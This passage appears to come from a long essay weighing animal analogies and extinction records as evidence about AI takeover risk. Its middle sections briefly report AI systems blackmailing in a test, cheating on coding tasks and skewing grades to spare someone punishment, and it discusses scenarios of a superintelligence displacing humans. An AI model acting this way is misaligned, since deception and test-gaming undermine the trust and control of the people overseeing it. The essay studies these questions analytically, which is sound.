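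Others argued that the most natural comparisons need the most caution. Comparing future AIs to today's chatbots is so natural, they said, that people may forget it is a comparison and assume that whatever keeps chatbots safe will keep working. People who compare AIs to aliens, by contrast, are admitting ignorance, since aliens might be friendly, hostile or uninterested in us. Barnett doubted that "alien" was so neutral, because it makes him think of Hollywood invaders bent on extermination.

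The most practical suggestion was to present analogies in pairs. A writer would give the comparison they favor and the best rival to it, then explain where AI lies between the two. For Cotra's chimpanzee and Barnett's golden retriever, that might look like this:

| | Pet chimpanzee | Golden retriever | Future superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have people selected it for good behavior? | No | Yes, over many generations | Yes, through training and testing |
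| Could it overpower the people around it? | Yes, as an adult | Rarely | Yes, by assumption |
| Does gentle behavior early on predict gentle behavior later? | No | Usually | Unknown |

Each animal matches the superintelligence in one of the first two rows and differs from it in the other. People who worry about AI think the second row matters more, and people who don't worry think the first does. Both groups want to know what belongs in the third row, but it can't be inferred from either animal.

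Counting more animals would not end the argument, because people would still disagree about which ones to count. One reader called the golden retriever the more selective choice, since people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. That is true if the reference class is all animals, but Barnett could reply that the right class is animals that people have bred for their behavior. Someone who sees AI as an ordinary technology would count inventions instead. Another reader suggested that analogies and reference classes lie on a single scale, and that a class is better the harder it is for opponents to answer it with an equally natural one. Drivers of the same age are a good class for an insurance company, but "species that met a more capable species" is a much weaker class for AI, because a critic can answer with dogs, corporations or electricity.

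The usual remedy is to use several reference classes and see how much the answer varies between them. Zach Freitas-Groff tried something like this for AI takeover and won a prize for it in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. But choosing and weighting the classes takes judgment, which motivated reasoning can still bias.

### When a shared feature counts

Philosophers have argued that resemblance alone is not enough to support an argument by analogy. Mary Hesse called the features that two things are known to share the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and the features nobody has checked the neutral analogy. An argument by analogy predicts that one of the neutral features is also shared. Hesse thought this prediction was justified only if the shared features were causally connected to the predicted one in the source (the case being argued from), and no known difference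 was essential to that connection. Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on analogy, has a similar test. The arguer must be able to state the link between the shared features and the predicted one, and there must be some reason to think the same link could hold in the target (the case being argued about), with no known difference that blocks it.

One of the encyclopedia's examples passes easily. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing synthetic drugs with chemical structures similar to morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S shape, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain. He didn't need to know exactly how morphine worked, because it was reasonable to suppose that the same action on the nervous system caused both the curled tail and the pain relief. The analogy gave him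 a reason to test meperidine for pain relief, and the proof that it worked came from later tests on rabbits, dogs and people.

Cotra's chimpanzee analogy is a worse guide to what is likely. A grown chimpanzee is dangerous because it is very strong and has inherited the aggression that helped its ancestors in the wild. AIs have no such ancestors, so something else would have to make them aggressive, and the comparison does not suggest what. The golden retriever analogy has a similar weakness. The dog is safe partly because breeders chose gentle dogs, which is a little like what AI developers do, but also because even a badly behaved dog can't take control from its owners.

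Russell's gorilla analogy is stronger than the chimpanzee analogy because planning and cooperation are at least part of the reason humans control what happens to gorillas. The known difference that might block the inference to AI is Carlsmith's point that people will control much of how AIs develop. This difference blocks the inference only if that control is reliable, which is not yet known.

In the oxygen analogy, the known difference between the cases bears directly on whether disaster follows, since people, unlike microbes, can notice a poison building up. This weakens the inference but doesn't block it completely, because people could notice a danger and still fail to stop it.

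### The parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett returned to the subject with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. They have a stake in the outcome, and they open by saying that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They complain that nearly every chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book either begins with an allegory or is a piece of fiction. In the chapter that explains why AIs would have the wrong goals, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and almost no research on real AIs.

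Yudkowsky and Soares use a parable about dragons to answer the objection that AI might improve slowly enough for people to keep it safe. If you enslave baby dragons, they say, it hardly matters how fast the dragons grow, because they will roast you once they are adults. Barnett and colleagues are particularly scornful of this parable. They reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether growing slowly would make them safer.

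That is a good objection, but their own answer also relies on imaginary people. They imagine parents using genetic engineering to make each generation smarter, until the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else. They say people could notice and correct problems at many stages along the way. They also compare the AIs of the near future to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. These comparisons are better than the dragons because they include a mechanism, in which gradual change leaves time to find and fix mistakes. But the argument's support comes from that mechanism, which a reader could assess without the comparison to Microsoft.

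Other reviewers differ on how much harm the parables do. *beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a forum post, gives them little or no value because they come without evidence. The *Book Review* in Transformer, a publication about AI, finds that they often get the point across, but it calls them needlessly self-referential and considers the book's style a bigger problem than its content. It also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares make much of human superiority over animals without convincingly explaining why humans keep monkeys around. A reader who liked the book replied that human activity has endangered more than half of all primate species, mostly as a side effect.

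The reviewer and the reader could both be right. Most monkey species still exist, but many are in danger of extinction. Monkeys can therefore illustrate either survival or destruction, depending on whether one counts extinct species or endangered ones. Barnett's condition would help, because calculating a base rate requires first deciding what counts as the outcome.

The book also compares giving a superintelligence safe goals to engineering space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where mistakes have severe consequences. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares admit in their online supplement that some comparisons make the problem look easier, but then list ways in which superintelligence could be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which do not copy or improve themselves. As Kraus says, this is just another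 analogy, and he offers one that points the other way. Nuclear weapons were developed from explosives that were already lethal, whereas the predecessors of superintelligence have so far been mostly harmless chat assistants. He doesn't claim that this settles anything, and he thinks it is far too early for skeptics to declare victory.

Collier, who shares the worry about superintelligence, makes a different complaint in *More Was Possible*. She writes that the book is full of examples that do not quite make sense, but its treatment of facts troubles her more. She calls its thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because it uses findings about current AI only when they support the argument. For example, the book emphasizes that engineers grow AIs through training rather than design them piece by piece, and it treats this as a reason to expect strange goals. Collier points out that Yudkowsky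 had already reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would design AIs by hand.

A comment on *contra collier on iabied*, a rebuttal of Collier's review, goes further. The comment, which appears to be Collier's own, says that the book spends a lot of time on analogies to technical problems that are hard because people have to attempt them without knowing what they will face, and that its case depends on our learning nothing about superintelligence from today's methods. We would then have little to reason from except theory and comparisons, but if today's AIs are informative, we can study them instead.

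### Whether evidence about present AIs replaces the comparisons

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* uses an example about war to argue for studying today's AIs. Most wars have had fewer than a million casualties, so it is reasonable to start by guessing that the next one will too. But it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine that way, because there is direct evidence about that war, and even poor direct evidence is worth more than an average over all wars. The post argues that very broad comparisons may have reasonably informed a best guess about AI in 2005, but that experiments on real AIs have now superseded them.

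Its main target is the comparison between natural selection and machine training, but a footnote extends the point to animals. Intelligence and the pursuit of goals always seem to go together in animals, so in 2015 it was natural to expect that any AI capable of intelligent behavior would have goals that were easy to see. Then chatbots arrived that could converse as well as most people while pursuing hardly any goals, which made intelligent animals a poorer guide. This lesson was reasonable, but it may not last. Kraus explains that businesses want AI agents that act more autonomously and pursue goals, because such agents could be useful and profitable.

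The war example also doesn't settle which kind of war superintelligence resembles. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so in that respect it is like a war that has not started. Evidence about present AIs is then more like the record of an earlier war between the same two countries than like a casualty report. That record is a much better guide than an average over all wars, but it could mislead badly if one side had since acquired far more powerful weapons.

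Barnett and colleagues think the direct evidence is reassuring. In November 2025 they wrote that millions of people use AIs every day, in situations that training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They say OpenAI's models became much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, since training repeatedly rewarded it for sounding friendly.

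Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without some specific reason to suspect it. The example works because people have eaten a vast number of cookies from coworkers and almost none contained poison. There is no such record for superintelligences. The example works better for present AIs, which have had an enormous number of conversations.

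Yudkowsky and Soares also offer direct evidence. They cite an AI that blackmailed someone in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a third that praised Hitler as signs that AIs have alien motives. Barnett and colleagues object that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all human behaviors. They are probably right, but this should not reassure anyone who takes the comparison with other species seriously, because humans acting on human motives drove the West African black rhino to extinction.

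A single experiment can also count against both sides. The *Book Review* in the newsletter Changing Lanes criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for not showing that a capable AI must come to want things. When the newsletter reposted the review, it added that a recent report from the AI company Anthropic suggests this might be starting to happen. Anthropic had asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time when told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the author, but only 3 percent of the time when told that a positive grade would.

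The result counts against the view that AIs simply do their task, because the threat of punishment should make no difference to a neutral grader. It also counts against the indifference claim, since the models acted as if they cared what happened to someone else. One experiment on grading provides little evidence about what a superintelligence would do with farmland. But unlike any fact about gorillas, it bears on the first premise of the argument about resources, that the AI gives human survival no weight.

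### The reply that AI is different

People who expect disaster also face analogies that seem reassuring. Someone might point out that for thousands of years powerful groups have kept control of people they coerced, or that no earlier technology has wiped out its makers. A common answer is that AI is different. For instance, coerced people had ordinary human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence would be stranger and far more capable.

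Critics charge that this answer can be used to dismiss any unfavorable base rate. By definition, no sample of past cases includes a superintelligence. Believers can say that enough intelligence would overcome any obstacle that stopped earlier technologies. And because nobody has specified exactly what the future system will be like, they can suppose that it differs from past cases in whatever way suits their argument. Critics say that if no observation can lower believers' estimates, it is unsurprising that well-informed people with the same facts give probabilities of disaster as far apart as 1 percent and 50 percent.

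They add that armchair arguments of this kind have been poor predictors. One example is the revolutionaries of tsarist Russia, who argued passionately about the role of the working class but overlooked much of what later proved important for economic growth, such as entrepreneurs and voluntary exchange. The warning may well be fair, though the example is hand-picked.

Sometimes AI is different in a way that matters. Electricity and television did not automate all mental work, but neither could do mental work at all, so they are poor evidence that AI won't. Under Hesse's and Bartha's tests, a difference blocks an inference when it affects the cause of the outcome, so the believer has to say which difference matters and how it changes the result. For example, people can check the argument that guarding one computer would not contain a superintelligence because it could copy itself, but they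 cannot check the claim that it "would find a way."

The objection is strongest against people who reject one analogy for a reason that also rules out their own. If a superintelligence is too unlike anything in the past for the history of technology to be a guide, then the history of gorillas is not a guide either. Skeptics can make the same mistake by rejecting the gorilla analogy because AIs are products that people design, and then comparing AIs to golden retrievers, which nobody designed in that sense either.

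### How often people use the comparisons, and whether they work

The best evidence on what people in this debate argue about comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study that first appeared in December 2025. The revised version analyzes nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series that has featured many prominent voices on AI. Two language models separately broke each guest's opinions about AI into premises and conclusions, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

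On existential risk, Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and looked for the premises on which the two sides clashed. They called a clash a root if it did not depend on any other. The type of each root was compared with how common that type of premise was in the arguments:

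| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests mentioned facts more than anything else but disagreed about them much less than that would suggest. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts. A better-documented extinction is therefore unlikely to change many minds, because the history of gorillas and rhinos falls mostly in the category of facts.

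The AI researcher Yann LeCun compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it over decades. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, compared permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues classified this clash of analogies as derivative, meaning that it follows from a disagreement about whether AI will progress gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and would disappear if the two men settled that. In this case, at least, each analogy seems to express a forecast its author already held.

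The study also grouped arguments that rely on the same causal story. Several of these stories are close relatives of the species comparisons:

| Argument about existential risk | Side | Chains of reasoning | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
| AI makes humans obsolete and becomes a successor species | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
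| A large gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable | Pessimistic | 6 | 4 |
| AI did not evolve, so it lacks the drives that would make it a threat | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| AIs that are curious about humans, or lose interest in them, leave them safe | Optimistic | 3 | 3 |

The argument about goals was roughly twice as common as the one about a successor species. The speakers in the last row reverse the indifference claim, expecting an AI that doesn't care about us to leave us alone. But the counts record causal stories, not mentions of animals. A guest could predict a successor species without mentioning any other species, or bring up chimpanzees while making the argument about goals. Podcast guests are also an unusual group and may argue quite differently from campaigners, politicians or people talking at home.

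Koçak and colleagues did not measure persuasion, but they cite an earlier project that brought small groups of opposing experts together for months of structured discussion about AI risk and produced little agreement. If months of discussion barely changed the experts' minds, one sentence about gorillas probably wouldn't either. People who have never thought about the subject, the main audience for these comparisons, might be much easier to influence.

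Barnett gives no measurements for his claim that analogies plant false pictures in people's minds, and his critics give none for their claim that most people need something concrete to hold on to. Neither the podcast study nor the expert discussions isolate the effect of a species comparison. To do so, researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same argument about resources with a gorilla, a golden retriever or no animal. They would ask people before and after how likely they think extinction is, and test whether they understood the argument. The results would support Barnett if the gorilla comparison raised people's estimates without improving their understanding, and would support the people who use it if it mainly helped readers see that killing does not require hatred.

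## What the record of species extinctions shows

Barnett would accept comparisons with other species as evidence if writers counted all the relevant cases instead of picking one. Biologists have compiled long lists of extinct species for their own purposes, and these lists are good enough to test several claims people make in arguments about AI.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 *Noema* essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, rejects the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. It accepts that humans have driven many species to extinction but denies that intelligence decides such cases. Its counterexample is the land plants that may have caused the Late Devonian extinction.

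Amphibian extinctions are another example, and their cause is less in doubt. The fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* has no brain, but it infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, which have brains even if they aren't clever. People have accidentally spread the fungus around the world, and *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, a 2020 review, lists 90 amphibian species as its confirmed or presumed victims.

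Richards and his co-authors are therefore right that a species can destroy a more intelligent one. This doesn't refute the gorilla comparison, which requires only that intelligence be one source of power over other species.

### Three routes to extinction

Richards and colleagues say that one species can drive another to extinction by competing with it for resources, by hunting or overconsuming it, or by altering its environment. They argue that none of these applied to AI when they wrote. People supplied AI systems with energy, chips and raw materials, so the systems were not competing with people for resources. An AI could not physically hunt anyone. Its effect on the climate depended on how many data centers people chose to build and how they powered them.

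They also argue that an AI that depends on people would have a reason to preserve them, just as people have a reason to preserve the plants that produce oxygen. They therefore think mutualism, in which both species benefit, is far more likely than competition. But they allow that a superintelligent AI might decide humans were a drain on resources if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and everything in between ran without people. They expect such an economy to take a long time to develop, with many opportunities for people to intervene along the way.

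People's dependence on other species protects some of them but not others. People need plants for food and oxygen, yet they have cleared vast areas of forest to grow the few kinds they want most. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep as many as it needed, which might be far fewer than eight billion.

A published reply to the essay accepts that AI depends on people for now, but argues that this may not last because governments have economic and military reasons to give AIs more authority over infrastructure. It holds that the threat is real whether full automation takes 15 years or 150. The reply also questions the use of the Devonian as a guide. Intelligence rarely decided which species survived over hundreds of millions of years, but in the past 100,000 years humans became so much more intelligent than other species that most of them are now at our mercy. That is a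 fair reason to give human history extra weight, though humans are only one example.

How long the dependence lasts will be partly determined by progress in robotics. Richards and colleagues thought that robotics was developing much more slowly than AI and would probably continue to, because programmers can copy and improve software far faster than anyone can build machines. By late 2026 this forecast looked doubtful. General-purpose AI models could both write text and control robots, and in a trial a humanoid robot had picked and packed parts on car production lines. But packing car parts is much easier than mining ore or building chip factories, and AIs still relied on people for nearly all of their hardware and power. The essay's description of the present was still accurate, but its reason for expecting the dependence to last had become weaker.

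### What has died out since 1500

The main list of extinct species is the Red List, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) maintains. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, used a version that covered 163,022 species. They focused mainly on genera, which are groups of closely related species. They counted a genus as extinct only if all its described species were gone, and dated the loss by the last record of a living specimen.

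They found that 102 genera had died out since 1500, or 0.45 percent of those with at least one assessed species. The Red List had 989 species extinctions, about 0.6 percent of the species assessed. Among the large groups, birds and mammals lost the highest share of their genera, at 1.6 percent each, while ray-finned fish, which include most familiar fish, lost only 0.08 percent.

Seventy-six percent of the extinct genera lived only on islands, compared with about 20 percent of all plant and animal species. If genera are distributed in roughly the same way as species, an island genus was about 13 times as likely to die out as a mainland one.

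These counts are certainly incomplete. The IUCN has assessed only 3 percent of the genera of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, and many species must have disappeared before anyone described them. There is also a bias in the other direction, because assessors seem to have paid special attention to insects that were already extinct. Wiens and Saban found 32 insect genera that had living species but only extinct ones on the IUCN's list.

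A second study by the same two biologists looked at the causes of 912 extinctions. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025), a University of Arizona summary, reports that the most common cause on islands was invasive species, such as the rats, pigs and goats that people brought with them. On continents, the most common cause was habitat loss, and most of the species lost there lived in fresh water.

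Of the causes of extinction, habitat loss most resembles the argument about resources. People want land or water for a farm, a town or a reservoir, and whatever lives there has nowhere else to go. Hawking's flooded anthill is a small example, and the Red List records many cases in which a whole species died out.

The record also includes a well-documented case of extinction as a side effect, which oxygenation and the Devonian do not provide. *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* (Peh and Bird, 2026) describes how people released the rosy wolfsnail, a predator, on several Pacific islands to control the giant African land snail, a pest. The wolfsnail attacked native snails instead and wiped out 51 species of one family in less than ten years. The case shows that people can cause extinctions without hostility, by pursuing a goal with powerful means and failing to foresee or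 prevent the effects on other species.

### The dispute over a sixth mass extinction

Writers on AI sometimes say that humans are causing a sixth mass extinction, but biologists disagree about whether this is true. In 2023 Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich argued that land vertebrates were losing genera at a rapidly accelerating rate, and that the losses could lead to the collapse of civilization. Wiens and Saban dispute the acceleration. In their data, the most genera were lost in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s, and losses have since slowed. They suggest that conservation has helped, but also that many of the most vulnerable genera were already extinct.

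Ceballos and Ehrlich defended their view in an email to CNN, reported in a story that KVIA carried. They said the species lost in the past century would normally have taken thousands of years to disappear. This can be true even if only a small share of species has died out, because the normal extinction rate is so low.

Biologists compare extinction rates by counting extinctions per million species-years, such as a million species watched for one year or 2,000 species watched for 500. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* gives a background rate of 0.1 to 1, and estimates of 150 to 260 for the past 500 years. The 989 extinctions on the Red List give a rate of only about 12. The higher estimates include species that nobody has assessed, partly by extrapolating from groups with many extinctions, such as land snails.

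If a rate *r* stays constant for *t* years, the share of species lost is 1 − e^(−*rt*/1,000,000). The three rates then lead to very different futures:

| Extinctions per million species-years | Share lost in 500 years | Share lost in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top of the background range) | 0.05% | 1% |
| 12 (documented on the Red List) | 0.6% | 11% |
| 150 (bottom of the higher estimates) | 7% | 78% |

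Each of the five earlier mass extinctions eliminated at least 75 percent of species, according to Wiens in Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*. After 10,000 years, losses would still be far below 75 percent at the documented rate but would have passed it at the higher rate. The disagreement is therefore largely about species missing from the list, which are hard to count. Estimates of the number of species on Earth range from two million to three trillion, according to Discover.

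Neither projection is a forecast. The Arizona Daily Star (2025) quotes Saban and Wiens as writing that past extinctions "should not necessarily be seen as a preview" of future ones, because most past losses were on islands, while most species now live on the mainland and face habitat loss. The Spectator Australia (2025) reports that one critic, the University of Hawaii biologist Robert Cowie, wrote that playing down a mass extinction supports people who would happily let it happen. That may be a reason for tact, but it isn't evidence about the extinction rate. Wiens and Saban gave a rejoinder the blunt title *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported* (2025).

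Extinction is also a narrow measure of harm. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) points out that many populations continue to shrink even as extinctions slow. The extinction counts are much more consistent with most species surviving contact with humans, many of them in smaller numbers and at human mercy, than with most dying out. As an analogy for AI, this is closer to Russell's worry about control than to predictions of human extinction.

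### Do superior competitors eliminate inferior ones?

Moravec made the most sweeping statement of the opposite view in his book *Robot*, where he wrote that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the passage alarming and made it famous by quoting it at length in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000).

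Moravec applied the rule to the economy. He argued that in a completely free market, robot companies would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, incidentally driving up prices until people could not afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots and supporting people "in high style".

Introduced species are a good test of his rule, because people have moved thousands of species into places where they met others with similar needs. Many of the newcomers have done serious harm. Peh and Bird went through 981 recorded extinctions and sorted them by whether invasive species played a part:

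| Role of invasive species | Share of extinctions |
|---|---|
| The only cause | 9% |
| One of several causes | 13% |
| Probably one of several causes | 10% |
| Possibly one of several causes | 3% |
| No known role | 66% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding. *Plant Invasions in Mountain Areas* reports that invasive species have contributed to around 60 percent of extinctions, nearly twice Peh and Bird's figure even with the doubtful cases included. Peh and Bird mention an earlier dispute in which one team linked 2 percent of extinctions to invaders, and another team reexamined the same species and linked 25 percent. Most of these extinctions went unobserved, so the figures depend heavily on how researchers interpret sparse records.

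*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* concludes that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to drive native species to extinction. The rosy wolfsnail, the brown tree snake on Guam and the Nile perch in Lake Victoria all did their damage by eating native species, and cats have helped drive at least 14 species of birds, mammals and reptiles to extinction. By contrast, the review found no documented case of a plant species going extinct solely because of invading plants. Nearly 20 percent of the plant species in North America came from elsewhere, yet Peh and Bird report little or no evidence that these have driven any native plant to extinction.

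Species that have lived together for a long time drive each other extinct even less often, at least in the period covered by records. The same review cites an analysis in which native species played a part in fewer than 3 percent of animal extinctions and fewer than 5 percent of plant extinctions, compared with 33 and 25 percent for alien species.

All this counts strongly against "almost never", but competition shouldn't be dismissed, partly because it works slowly. A tree can live for centuries and its seeds can lie in the soil for years, so a plant species may be doomed long before the last individual dies. Biologists call a backlog of such delayed extinctions an extinction debt. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* uses a mathematical model to show how an invader that has escaped its natural enemies and is repeatedly reintroduced by people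 could eventually eliminate similar native species from an area. In the model, the native species first decline gradually, and extinction is most likely when the habitat is also disturbed in some other way.

According to *Invasive alien insects represent a clear but variable threat to biodiversity*, several invasive ants, including the Argentine ant and the red imported fire ant, have driven native species locally extinct by outcompeting them, though those species may survive elsewhere.

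Introduced species can also do harm without predation or competition, such as when goats destroy a bird's habitat. *Harms of introduced large herbivores outweigh benefits to native biodiversity* examined animals such as goats and wild boar, and found that mechanisms other than predation caused 670 of their 679 strong negative effects on islands.

A machine economy that covered farmland with solar panels would most closely resemble humans clearing a forest, rather than a rival plant or a predatory snake. People who clear a forest are competing for land in the everyday sense, but biologists record the result as habitat loss. The finding that competitors rarely cause extinctions is therefore about species with similar ways of life, and is little reassurance about a newcomer that rebuilds the landscape for its own purposes.

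### The mammals of South America

Moravec's evidence for his rule was the meeting of North and South American mammals. He wrote that South America, like Australia today, was once home to marsupials. After a land bridge rose at Panama, he said, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all of them within a few thousand years because they had slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems.

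Fossil research does not support this account. The Conversation's *South America is filled with mammals of North American origin* explains that South America had many mammals that were not marsupials, including sloths, anteaters, armadillos and its own hoofed animals. Sloths, anteaters and armadillos still live there, as do monkeys and the marsupial opossums. Opossums and armadillos also spread north and are now common in much of the United States.

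The exchange also took far longer than Moravec thought. The land bridge formed about 3 million years ago, but Courthouse News reports that some animals had begun to cross roughly 10 million years ago and that crossings peaked in the Ice Age, which began about 2.6 million years ago. The northern immigrants did very well, but only about half of South America's mammals today descend from them.

Many southern mammals did die out, leaving fewer to move north, but it is unclear whether the northerners were responsible. According to WordDisk, a reference site, South America's marsupial-like predators and most of its hoofed mammals were already gone when the animals that supposedly outcompeted them arrived, so the two groups probably never met. The page has no named author, but many paleontologists agree on when the predators declined. Some of the hoofed mammals did overlap with the newcomers. *Toxodon*,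 which looked a little like a rhinoceros, lived alongside them for more than two million years and disappeared only after people reached the continent.

The example therefore does not show that slightly superior species quickly eliminate their competitors. But Moravec's economic argument does not depend on the example, because whether robot companies would price people out of food and land is a question for economists.

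### People and the large mammals of the Ice Age

The best biological evidence for worries about AI comes from the time when humans first spread around the world. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a forum essay by a writer who posts as kpurens, argues that large mammals died out soon after people arrived on one landmass after another, and that the animals of the Americas had already survived many similar changes in climate without major losses. It concludes that intelligent agents can quickly outcompete others and cause significant extinctions.

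By common tallies, the Americas lost roughly three-quarters of their genera of large mammals around the end of the Ice Age, and Australia lost an even larger share tens of thousands of years earlier. Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, lost only about a fifth. The clearest case of large animals dying out after people arrived is New Zealand. People settled there around 1300, and within about two centuries they had hunted all nine or so species of moa to extinction, including some that were taller than a person.

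Climate may still have contributed in places. Woolly mammoths on St. Paul Island, off Alaska, died out about 5,600 years ago without meeting a human, probably because the island ran short of fresh water. In the Americas, people arrived as the climate was changing quickly, which makes the two causes hard to separate. But climate alone does not easily explain why the losses came at such different times in different places, and so often after people arrived.

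The hunting did not need to be intense, because large mammals breed slowly. If a population of 10,000 animals can grow by at most 3 percent a year and hunters kill an extra 4 percent, it shrinks by about 1 percent a year. The hunters might hardly notice the decline in a single lifetime, but after a little over 500 years fewer than 50 animals are left. These numbers are invented, but people could have eliminated a species in this way without planning to or knowing it.

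Some of the species that died out were probably never hunted much. Sabre-toothed cats depended on large prey, and Klotz (2026) explains in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that this specialization became fatal when the prey declined. If human hunting caused that decline, the cats died out as a side effect.

The essay is wrong to treat these extinctions mainly as the result of competition. It says the losses were concentrated among large mammals that would have competed with people directly or indirectly, but most of those mammals were plant-eaters that people hunted for food. The size of animals such as mammoths made them worth hunting and their numbers slow to recover. Their extinction is therefore more like the killing of rhinos for their horns than a contest between rivals.

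The essay ends more hopefully, suggesting that African animals survived because they had evolved with humans, and that people might likewise adapt to AI as it develops. This is a reason to prefer slow progress to sudden leaps, as Barnett does. But African animals adapted over a great many generations, as the less wary ones died. People could adapt much faster by learning, although they would still need enough warning and a chance to recover from early mistakes.

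In a comment on the essay, another reader pointed out that perhaps a dozen species of upright, humanlike apes have lived in the past several million years, and that only ours is left. The reader expected humans to go extinct, as *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis* did, if advanced AI came to compete with us. But those three disappeared long before our species appeared about 300,000 years ago, so modern humans cannot have displaced them. The Neanderthals and a few other extinct species did overlap with us. They are probably the closest natural example of a species with our intelligence meeting a slightly different one, but there are very few such cases, and the reasons these species disappeared are uncertain.

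### Gorillas and ants

The two animals that appear most often in arguments about AI have not died out, and one of them, the mountain gorilla, has become more numerous. Only a few hundred were alive in the 1980s. Guards, veterinarians and income from tourism helped them recover, and by 2018 there were more than 1,000. The IUCN then moved them from "critically endangered" to "endangered".

Mountain gorillas are a subspecies with a small population and receive an unusual amount of attention. Western lowland gorillas are far more numerous, probably over 300,000, but their numbers have been falling because of hunting, disease and the loss of forest. The mountain gorillas' recovery and the lowland gorillas' decline both fit Russell's use of the example, since human actions largely determine each outcome. But the recovery weakens any version of the argument that treats decline as the natural result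 of meeting a smarter species, because it shows that modest concern, backed by money and guards, can be enough to reverse it.

People have shown no concern for ants and have destroyed many colonies while building roads and dams. Ants as a group have still thrived, because they are small, breed quickly and can live on scraps of land that people don't use. Biologists estimate that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or some 2.5 million for every person, and that they outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined.

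Ants are a poor guide to what would happen to humans if an AI were indifferent to them. A person needs much more space, food and clean water than an ant, and takes many years to grow up. Humans are equally indifferent to many less adaptable insects, which have declined sharply.

### What base rate the record gives

A single number would be convenient, but the record offers several. They depend on which cases seem similar enough to a meeting between humans and a superintelligence:

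| Reference class | Share that died out |
|---|---|
| Genera of ray-finned fish since 1500 | 0.08% |
| All species on the Red List since 1500 | 0.6% |
| Genera of birds or mammals since 1500 | 1.6% |
| Genera of large mammals in Africa in the late Ice Age | About 20% |
| Genera of large mammals in the Americas after people arrived | About 75% |
| Other human species that overlapped with ours | 100%, from a handful of cases |

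The rows differ in more than their outcomes. A genus dies out only when all its species do, so the share of species lost can be higher than the share of genera lost. The Ice Age losses took place over thousands of years, and the fossil record is incomplete. But better data would not eliminate the difference between less than 1 percent and 75 percent.

A reader who is unsure which class fits could take a weighted average. A 90 percent chance that the Red List is the right guide and a 10 percent chance that the Americas are gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 75, or about 8 percent. Equal weights give about 38 percent. Nearly all of the risk in both calculations comes from the second class, so the result depends mainly on how much weight that class deserves, which cannot be determined from the extinction counts.

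The traits that made species vulnerable help a little in judging the risk to humans. Klotz reviews studies of mass extinctions and finds that the survivors tended to have small bodies, varied diets and wide geographic ranges. Intelligence does not appear among the traits that helped. He also cites a study finding that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and produce smaller litters. Humans are large and breed slowly, like the extinct mammals of the Americas, but they share the survivors' varied diets and wide geographic range.

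Klotz uses this evidence to argue that general intelligence may be bad for a species' long-term survival, since only humans have created threats to their own existence. This evidence is less useful for judging how dangerous an intelligent species is to other species. Humans wiped out the moas long before nuclear weapons existed, so a later nuclear war that destroyed humanity would not have saved them.

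Humans' wide range might also protect them less from an AI than from another animal. Island species died out so often because they had no experience of the newcomers and nowhere to escape to. People have no experience of a superintelligence, and they would have nowhere to escape to if its factories or weapons could reach every continent. The comparison with island species would fail if AIs still depended on power stations and chip factories run by people, because rats that reach an island don't need its birds to keep them alive.

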